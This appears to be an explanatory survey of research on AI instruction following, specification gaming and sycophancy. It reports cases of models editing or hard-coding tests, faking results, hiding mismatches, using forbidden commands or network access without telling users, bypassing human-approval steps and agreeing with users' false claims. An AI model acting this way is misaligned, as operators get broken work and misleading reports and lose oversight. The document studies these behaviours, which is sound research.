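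Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic found that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than any Claude model it had released before. It also falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often. It outperforms its predecessors on most of Anthropic's capability tests, so in this case the more capable model also obeyed stated limits better.

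The result comes from an automated audit in which one AI model plays the user, sets up a situation and probes the model under test, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model. The measure covers limits that a user or business sets on the model's actions, so it is closer to testing instructions like "don't delete anything" than style rules like a ban on commas.

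Operators can use the audit to rank models, but not to estimate how often to expect a lapse. The judge scores nearly every session on nearly every type of behaviour, including sessions where little was at stake for that behaviour, and Anthropic warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret. An earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, was the judge, and it also served as the investigator along with a variant of itself. Any blind spot it shares with the new model could go unnoticed.

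Anthropic also lists gaps in coverage, including very long sessions, where an operator's instruction can be lost, as Summer Yue's was. The same audit found the new model slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to bypass steps that required human approval, a problem that matters mostly for agents.

The evidence from Olmo and Claude shows that reasoning models can learn to follow instructions better, but it doesn't show that they still do so when the task is difficult and has many constraints. Testing that directly would require running the 2026 models on a test like MathIF, with several constraints attached to problems hard enough to require long reasoning.

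### Changing one property of a text without changing others

A checklist covers only what the operator thought to write down. Suppose a teacher asks for a harder version of a text for advanced pupils and gets one that is harder but also stiff and formal. The model has followed the instruction, and a program that checks reading level would pass the new text. To catch this kind of failure, Chang and colleagues measured several properties of a text, including some that the model was not asked to change.

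They described every text by four numbers between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A text then becomes a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request becomes an arrow from the original text, *s*, to a target, *t*. The model's output, *o*, is another point. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between *t* and *o*. It has two parts, which correspond to the miscalibration and side effects described earlier:

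*miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ distance from s to t*

*side effects = error at right angles to the requested direction ÷ distance from s to o*

Two of the dimensions are enough to describe the teacher's request. Suppose the original text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the teacher wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty rises by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25. Formality also rises by 0.3, which the teacher didn't request. The text moves a straight-line distance of about 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3 divided by 0.42, or about 0.71. This score is close to the median for the best Llama model that Chang and colleagues tested.

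Larger models got better at judging how much to change a text, but their total steering error hardly improved. It was 0.452 for the newest and joint largest Llama model, compared with 0.770 for choosing targets at random. This is partly because some properties tend to occur together in ordinary writing. When asked only to make a text harder to read, the model usually made it more formal as well.

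A writer can change a text's difficulty without changing its formality, because the difficulty score depends on the length of words and sentences and the formality score on the mix of parts of speech. The model's steering error was 0.404 when a request called for changing both in the same direction, which is the usual pattern, and 0.535 when it called for changing them in opposite directions. An operator with an unusual request therefore gets less control than one with a common request, even though both have stated clearly what they want.

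Better prompts helped only a little, and side effects remained severe even when the prompt said to change nothing else. Repeated attempts worked better. When Chang and colleagues kept the best of four rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its steering error was 0.404, lower than the much stronger GPT-4.1's 0.429 in one attempt. The small model could produce better rewrites than it usually did, which is the steerability gap that Vafa and colleagues found with images. But a program chose the best rewrite by calculating how far each one was from the target. A person would have to read all four and might not notice a small shift in formality.

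Training a model directly to reduce steering error had mixed results. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to penalise this error in the small Llama model, considering only difficulty and formality. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, lower than the best of 128 attempts by the original model. Nearly all of the gain came from better judging the size of the requested change. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the original model had copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which causes no side effects.

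The training also nearly closed the gap in side effects between usual and unusual combinations of requests, but mostly because the score for usual combinations got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for unusual combinations barely changed, going from 0.330 to 0.317.

### Which kinds of instruction have improved

Models have improved most at following single, explicit, checkable instructions. GPT-3 often missed the request entirely, whereas by 2025 a small open model could satisfy most of the constraints in IFEval. The latest Claude model also seems better at respecting explicit limits on its actions. Larger models are better at adopting a described viewpoint and at judging how much of a change the operator wants. These last two gains come partly from capability itself, because they appear when larger models are compared with smaller ones in the same family.

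There is much less evidence that models have improved at leaving alone what the operator did not mention. The reasoning models of 2025 still struggled to follow several constraints at once, particularly on hard problems. The argument that developers train what they can measure fits this pattern better than a general rise or fall in control does. Reasoning training made models worse at following instructions when developers rewarded only correct mathematics, and better when they also rewarded following instructions.

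As models get better at following single constraints, they eventually get better at following long lists, but they have to be very reliable on each one. Suppose an operator gives a model ten constraints, and the model follows each one 95% of the time, independently of the rest. It will follow all ten in only about 60% of jobs. At 99% per constraint, it will follow all ten in about 90% of jobs and still break at least one in the other 10%.

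## Do more capable models exploit badly specified tasks more?

Tests of instruction following rely on the request and the check on the work agreeing, but in practice they may not. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that tells whether a number is prime, and supplies tests for it to pass. One test mistakenly requires the function to answer that 7 is not prime, so no correct function can pass them all. The agent could write a correct function, leave that test failing and point out the mistake. Or it could add a line that answers "not prime" whenever the input is 7, and report that all the tests pass.

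Adding that line is *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that the model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on whatever evaluates the work. By this definition, a model that writes a wrong function and fails the tests has made an error but hasn't gamed the specification. Flattery can qualify if the evaluator is a person who likes agreement. When a model games the tests, the operator doesn't get a working function and can't tell this from the test report alone.

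### Early experiments with flawed rewards

The first systematic experiments were on targets that developers set during training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar and an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes on these rewards, then scored each network by the intended reward.

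In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway. Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the motorway. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and kept it there. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

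The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched strategies, so a developer extrapolating from smaller networks would have had little warning. The true reward did not fall this way for the remaining four flawed rewards. In the Atari game, one flawed reward encouraged a plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true aim was a high score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points. A flawed reward may do little harm when the skill it encourages also serves the true aim.

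Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the problem in language models. Developers often train these against a *reward model*, such as the one that predicted raters' preferences for InstructGPT. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

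One way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger *n* moves the chosen answers further from the model's original behaviour. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, *d*, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gain in true score followed a simple curve:

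*gain = d × (α − β × d)*

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's flaws pull it down. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and would return to zero when *d* is 5. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets.

Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) estimates that performance grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. Once data is the limit, a developer has to square the number of comparisons to double the useful divergence, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million.

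Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model for both. They expected the larger model to exploit the reward model's flaws faster, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its predicted and true scores was about the same. The amount of optimisation had a large effect and model size had very little, though they tested only two sizes. Neither experiment reproduces an operator's position, because operators give instructions to a model that is already trained.

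### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, turned the prime-number problem into a benchmark for finished models. They took 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, and had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the written request. One version makes a single expected answer wrong, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. They instructed the models to follow the written request, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were flawed. A program that follows the request can't pass, so the share of tasks a model passes is its cheating rate.

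When one test expected a wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% (three of 103) of the LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench the model had tools and a whole project to edit, whereas on LiveCodeBench it could only submit answers and read the results. Better tools raised both performance and cheating on SWE-bench. A cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the task and the tools.

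Models that were better at the original SWE-bench tasks generally cheated more on the altered ones, but among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones cheated less. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on 70% of the tasks with a single wrong answer, while the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated on 54% and 48%. OpenAI's newer models improved less. Comparisons between released models can't isolate the cause, but the Claude results show that more capable models don't always cheat more.

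Some of the cheating took skill. One altered test required a value to equal two different pieces of text at once. GPT-5 created a new kind of object that counted as equal to any text, so both comparisons succeeded. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, which we wouldn't expect if they cheat mainly because they are stuck. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a complicated project before it can take a shortcut.

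These rates, including GPT-5's three-quarters, come from tasks in which honest work is certain to fail the tests. It is much less clear how often models game tasks in everyday use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence on reward hacking only "weakly plausible", partly because nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions. They drew on two studies of reward hacking and on systems available up to mid-2025, so their rating reflects a shortage of realistic tests more than reassuring results.

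### Before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a wider range of work in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In a sales setting, the model can reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a customer service setting, the model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the test is whether it withholds the link more often from an angry customer than from a happy one. In a data entry setting, the model has to summarise articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

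To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by further training the first. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The training had included coding problems, so the models may have learned similar tricks from them.

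Some of the increase reflects greater ability. Before reasoning training, the models struggled in complicated settings such as data entry, where a model must be able to work with the files to fake an entry in them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether reasoning training had rewarded specific exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model showed the smallest increase, 32%. Its starting version had already been trained to imitate other models' written reasoning. Reasoning training had made the 7-billion-parameter version much better at obeying checkable constraints. If the two sizes respond alike, the same training can make a model follow the wording of a request more closely and also make it more likely to exploit the way someone checks the result.

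Many operators can choose how long a model reasons. All six models in this part of the study gamed more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with reasoning off as at any other setting. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming, so operators can't rely on lower effort to reduce it.

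### Large programs and hidden tests

Honest work can succeed in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which sets agents 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser of about 1,500 lines and the largest an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and a set of tests that check each feature separately. A hidden set checks the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. The measure of gaming is a subtraction:

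*gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed*

In a database task, for example, visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as measured by the general knowledge exam MMLU, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. The gap was larger for longer programs. Among the worst runs, at the 90th percentile, it widened by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

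Much of the gap probably measures inability to build the whole system. The database failed because its parts could not share information, and Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. They examined the programs by hand and found deliberate exploits rare. They also added combined tests to the visible set, which should have closed the gap if agents could build the whole system but had lacked a reason to. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but it barely changed on several others and grew by 25 points on a C compiler. The gap is also an unreliable measure of quality, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

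The C compiler task also produced the clearest case of cheating. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software that managed the run selected the lookup table over this compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

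In that case the software around the model helped select the cheat, much as best-of-n sampling selects answers that exploit a flawed reward model. An earlier version of the project gave agents up to 100 attempts to speed up code for graphics chips. The share of tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 after a hundred. The models' weights did not change between those steps, so an operator who lets a tool keep trying until the score goes up can get more cheating from the same model.

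When a program passes its tests but doesn't work, the remedy depends on the cause. If the agent couldn't combine features, the operator needs a smaller task or a stronger model. If the agent was exploiting the tests, a stronger model might only exploit them more cleverly.

### Why the studies disagree

These results conflict less once the need to cheat is separated from the readiness to do it. As a rough model:

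*gaming rate = chance that honest work fails the check × chance that the model games the check when honest work fails*

In ImpossibleBench, honest work always fails, so the first term is 1 and only the second can vary between models. SpecBench tasks do have an honest solution, and stronger models are more likely to find it.

Suppose a weak agent's honest work would fail in 40 of 100 jobs, and it games 30% of those, or 12 jobs. A stronger agent's honest work would fail in only 10, but it games 60% of those, or 6 jobs. The stronger agent games half as many jobs overall, although it is twice as likely to game a job when honest work would fail. If its operator then gives it harder jobs, so that honest work would again fail in 40 of 100, it games 24. These numbers are invented, but they show how a stronger model could look worse on ImpossibleBench, better on SpecBench, and worse again as programs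 get longer.

| Study | What varied | What counted as gaming | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Size of networks trained on flawed rewards | High flawed reward, low true reward | More under five of nine rewards |
| Gao and colleagues | Size of the model being optimised | Gap between predicted and true score | Almost none |
| Zhong and colleagues | Released models | Passing tests that contradict the request | Generally more, but less among Claude models |
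| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning training | High-scoring actions nobody intended | More after training |
| Zhao and colleagues | Released models and program size | Passing visible tests, failing hidden ones | Smaller gaps, but wider ones on larger programs |

The example of the robot arm and Lego block also suggested that skill can reduce gaming as well as increase it. Training makes the effect of skill harder to isolate, because it can separately change a model's readiness to cheat. Reasoning training seems to have increased both skill and readiness to cheat in the open models, while Anthropic's later models became more skilled and less ready to cheat.

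### How much the wording matters

ImpossibleBench also shows how much an operator's wording can change the result. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest asked for a function that matched the description and passed all the tests. A second left out the request to pass the tests. The strictest told the model to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if any were flawed, and not to shape the code around them.

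GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of tasks under both of the looser prompts and on 1% under the strictest. The strictest prompt lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from above 85% to 33%. Lack of skill cannot explain the cheating, because each model's weights were the same under every prompt and the prompts did not significantly change performance on the original, solvable tasks.

This counts against the idea that models game tasks mainly because they fail to grasp the purpose. But the looser prompts are somewhat ambiguous. When a request says both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, and the two conflict, no answer can do both. Even when the prompt didn't require passing, the software reported each failed test to the model and let it try again, which a person might also take as a hint that passing was the goal.

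Prompt wording had much less effect on the larger projects. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a loose prompt and 54% with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55% to 50%. These tasks are closer to professional programming, so the fall from over 85% to 1% probably overstates how much a careful prompt helps at work.

Giving the model a way out worked better there. Zhong and colleagues told models that if they found an error in the task, they could end it by submitting a short code phrase asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating on the same SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed far less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar split when they let models abandon or skip an impossible task. Gaming fell sharply in models from OpenAI and xAI, and stayed level or rose slightly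 in the others. The results also varied by task. In data entry, where models were told to skip anything impossible, the rate dropped below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, which was at 7%.

An operator may not know what wording would prevent gaming. The programmer with the faulty prime test would have corrected it if they had known it was faulty. The second of the looser prompts, which asks for the described function and forbids changes to the tests, is a sensible request, and a user could easily write it without suspecting that three more sentences would greatly change the result. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried explicitly forbidding the exact exploit, which reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. But they expect such warnings to work less well in real deployments, where people wouldn't know all the possible exploits.

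A general invitation to stop and report a problem requires less work from the operator, because it covers flaws that nobody has foreseen. However, it slightly lowered performance on solvable tasks. Its benefit also depends so much on the model that an operator who learned to use it with one company's product can't assume it works with another's.

Restricting access to the tests can help when changing the instructions doesn't. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, which was the main way Claude models cheated, and preserved their performance on solvable tasks. It did not stop a model from writing special cases into its own code, as in the prime example. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse at legitimate work because they could no longer learn from their failures.

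### Have newer models become less prone to gaming?

Anthropic now runs similar tests on its own models. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, impossible coding tasks with and without a warning against cheating. The system card shows the rates only in charts, but *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the card, lists them. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the tasks without the warning and 20.0% with it. Its less capable predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated on 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it. The warning reduced cheating by almost half in Mythos Preview and by about a sixth in Opus 4.6.

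Anthropic also tested office tasks on a computer, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The right response is to tell the user, but a model that games the task writes the missing email itself and forwards it. According to the same notes, Mythos Preview gamed these tasks 13.3% of the time with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with a warning, while Opus 4.6 gamed them 24.0% of the time with the neutral prompt and 31.6% with the warning. The warning may therefore have been useless or even harmful with the older model. In both tests, the more capable model gamed less and responded better to its instructions.

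Anthropic constructs these tests separately from its training tasks, which makes the improvement more convincing, but the tests cover only one developer's models and loopholes the company already knew to look for. During training, Mythos Preview also found loopholes that take considerable skill. In about 0.05% of training episodes, it tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would make its task easier, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. Prompting it to avoid such behaviour did not always work.

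The system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, lists no impossible-task test in its contents, so the model's rate can't be compared with those figures. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of the model's training. In some of them, as with earlier models, Opus 5 edited or deleted tests to pass, or tried to meet the grading criteria it guessed were in use instead of doing the requested task. In a separate behavioural audit, Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more than Claude Mythos 5 did.

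While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Opus 5 had calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice accounting question that didn't offer that answer. The model guessed that the answer key said 3,600, chose that, and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic found answers at least this misleading in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An operator would struggle to catch one because the explanation looks like an ordinary solution.

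GPT-6 Astra did not exceed its authorised target in OpenAI's test for that behaviour, which also suggests that developers can improve the behaviours they measure. But exceeding a target differs somewhat from faking a result, and neither company's tests show how its newest models behave on long programming projects with faulty tests.

### Do models learn to pursue the score itself?

In training, a model might learn separate tricks, such as deleting a failing test, or a more general habit of working out what the grader will reward and producing it. The difference matters to operators because a developer can remove known tricks one at a time, whereas a general habit could appear in any task whose result is checked.

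Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a general habit of reward-seeking in versions of o3 from successive stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. The run included no safety training, so the result shows how reinforcement learning changed the model, and a released product may behave differently.

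Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, give a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. A general strategy of seeking reward can earn it in almost any task, while a trick that works in only one kind of task earns it only there. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour the general strategy. If so, the broad training that makes a model useful for many jobs could also make it more inclined to satisfy the check instead of doing what the person who wrote it wanted.

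Opus 5 shows a hint of this. During internal use, it fetched a web page with a command its instructions had forbidden and didn't tell the user. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see its action, although this was not a training task. This is weak evidence because it is a single reading and the translation may be inaccurate.

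## Do more capable models flatter their users more?

A tenant gives a chatbot a lease and writes, "I think I can leave in May without a penalty. Is that right?" Under the lease, the earliest date is July. The tenant is guessing and wants to know the correct date. If the chatbot answers that May is fine, it has treated the guess as a request for agreement. This is *sycophancy*, which means sacrificing accuracy or sound judgment to match what the user believes or wants to hear. It is a steering failure because the user's words changed the answer in a way the user did not intend. It is also hard to notice because the wrong answer confirms what the user already thought.

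The lease case is an example of *deference*, in which the model adopts a view that the user stated with the question. In *capitulation*, the model abandons a correct answer later in the conversation, when the user questions it. The chatbot correctly says July, the tenant asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason, and the chatbot switches to May. In *social validation*, the model reassures the user about their behavior when most people would not, though there may be no factual error. For example, the tenant describes shouting at the landlord and asks if that was fair, and the chatbot offers reassurance where most people would say no.

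A chatbot should sometimes change its answer, for example when the tenant points to a clause it overlooked. A model that never did so would avoid sycophancy, but users could not correct its mistakes.

### Early suspects: size and human approval

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave language models short biographies of users with known opinions and asked questions on which people disagree. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would prefer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. This suggested that sycophancy would get worse as models improved.

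Sharma and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2023, that a model trained to win people's approval could learn to agree with them. They studied the human ratings that developers use in preference training and found that matching the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that public accounts attribute such lapses to developers giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users like. Returning to the earlier version fixed the problem, which suggests that training can make a model much more or less flattering without changing its capability much.

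### How approval turns into agreement

Shapira and colleagues set out the mechanism step by step. People compare two answers to a prompt that contains a false belief, one agreeing with it and one correcting it. Some prefer the agreeing answer because it feels supportive, or because they share the mistake. A reward model trained on these comparisons then learns to score agreement more highly on such prompts. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. In an idealised form, this last step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

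*new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)*

Here β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before optimisation, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. The model then agrees about 40% of the time with β at 1, and about 65% with β at 2. If the reward is instead 1 for correcting and 0 for agreeing, agreement falls to about 8% with β at 1.

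The formula also shows how knowledge can protect a model from learning to flatter users. Optimisation amplifies answers the model already gives, so if a model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, there is little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took many questions that contained a user's mistake and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of several answers, increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the raters rewarded. The researchers' theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts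 the direction of the change better than its size.

### Following models through training

If preference training were the main cause, sycophancy should appear mostly at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The figures are the percentages of responses that were sycophantic.

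| Behaviour | Model | Base | After examples | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
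| Social validation | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Social validation had risen sharply by the time the models finished learning from examples, and it changed little afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during the reinforcement learning after preference training.

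These results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of the training examples, so they could have passed on a tendency to agree. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data showed more of an internal pattern linked to sycophancy than the rejected answers did. At least some of Olmo 3's preference pairs came from models, and those pairs are weak evidence of what human raters like.

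Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that deference and capitulation have different origins. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages, mostly on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. Every base model shifted towards an option named in the prompt, and shifted further if a professor had endorsed it than if an unreliable stranger had. But mentioning the option without endorsing it produced at least half the shift that the professor's endorsement did, which means that much of the shift did not come from respect for the source.

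When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, but the released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Post-trained models gave in even more often when the reply named an alternative. They followed "I think the answer is X" on 61% to 100% of questions when it came as a reply, compared with 12% to 52% when it came with the question. In Tülu 3, capitulation peaked after training on examples and then fell with preference training, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every training stage.

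Yang's group, by contrast, found that base models gave up correct answers more than half the time. The results may differ because Yang's group used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao's group challenged answers without giving a reason. Base models are also hard to test in conversation, and Yao's group had to exclude one that stopped answering properly after the user's reply.

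*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 741 versions of models from 30 lineages. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict on a moral case themselves, so that every version started from the same position, and compared the effects of a user's objection and a neutral remark. In one case, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict, the chance that the model Hermes-3 would reverse it rose from 12% to 94%.

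In most lineages, deference and capitulation were present before post-training. At the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, a contrary opinion added 24 percentage points to the chance of a reversal. 2,000 training steps later, after the developers had introduced data containing instructions, it added 59 points. Another model, Apertus, showed little capitulation until it was trained on examples. From base model to release, the typical change was 11 points, up in some lineages and down in others.

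This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Yao and colleagues, who mostly studied older models. If developers mix instructions into pretraining, a base model can pick up habits that models once acquired later in training. The setups also differ, because Huang and Cai's models abandoned a verdict someone else had written for them, which may be easier than abandoning their own.

Huang and Cai also found that models built on the same base gave way on different questions. Predicting where the released Tülu 3 would give way from the version at its own preference stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting it from a sibling built on the same base removed only 19%. A user who has learned when to distrust one product may therefore have to relearn this for another, even if the two have similar average scores.

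### Larger models hold on to facts better

All of these studies compare stages of training more than sizes of model. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared both, using 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how strongly a model preferred the right answer to a wrong one:

*margin = log(probability of right answer) − log(probability of wrong answer)*

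A model changes its answer when pressure from the user lowers this margin below zero. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 99%, and the rest goes to a single wrong answer. Their margins are about 2.2 and 4.6. If a user's opinion lowers both by 3, the first model switches and the second does not, although the user influenced them equally.

Among instruction-trained models, larger ones changed their answers less often, whether the questions were easy or hard for them. Among base models, size made little difference. Instruction training made 17 of 23 models more resistant to changing their answers, and nearly all the exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Most of this benefit came from a larger confidence margin, and there was no clear sign that tuned models were less suggestible relative to their confidence. The benefit of size on factual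 questions therefore depends on training.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found a similar result with 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. Larger models abandoned right answers less often, but every model was less accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. The most damaging wording, "We think the answer is X", presented the wrong answer as a shared belief and cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Larger models were no better at correcting their own errors when the user's suggestion was also wrong.

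Other comparisons show a weaker link with capability. *SyPS* (2026) found that the largest model it tested, at 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false pressure 18.0% of the time, compared with 13.0% for GPT-4.1. The study attributes the gap to GPT-4.1 being initially more inclined to accept claims as true, which left it less room to give in further.

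Yao and colleagues point out that a larger margin protects a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. A user who is right may therefore find a confident model harder to correct.

### Do stronger models give in more on hard problems?

Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, found a case where the stronger model repeated a user's wrong answer more often. Chang added a note to each of 100 long mathematics problems in which the user claimed to have calculated the answer and gave a wrong number. GPT-3.5 never gave the user's number, while GPT-5.1 gave it eight times. GPT-5.1 also solved 76% of the problems, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) repeats these figures and calculates that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not appear to be an independent replication.

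Chang argues that sycophancy takes skill. To accept a wrong hint, a model has to find a plausible way to get from its own working to the user's number, and GPT-3.5 could not do this on hard problems. In one example, GPT-5.1 correctly counted 360 stories, then invented a 10% bonus to reach the user's answer of 396.

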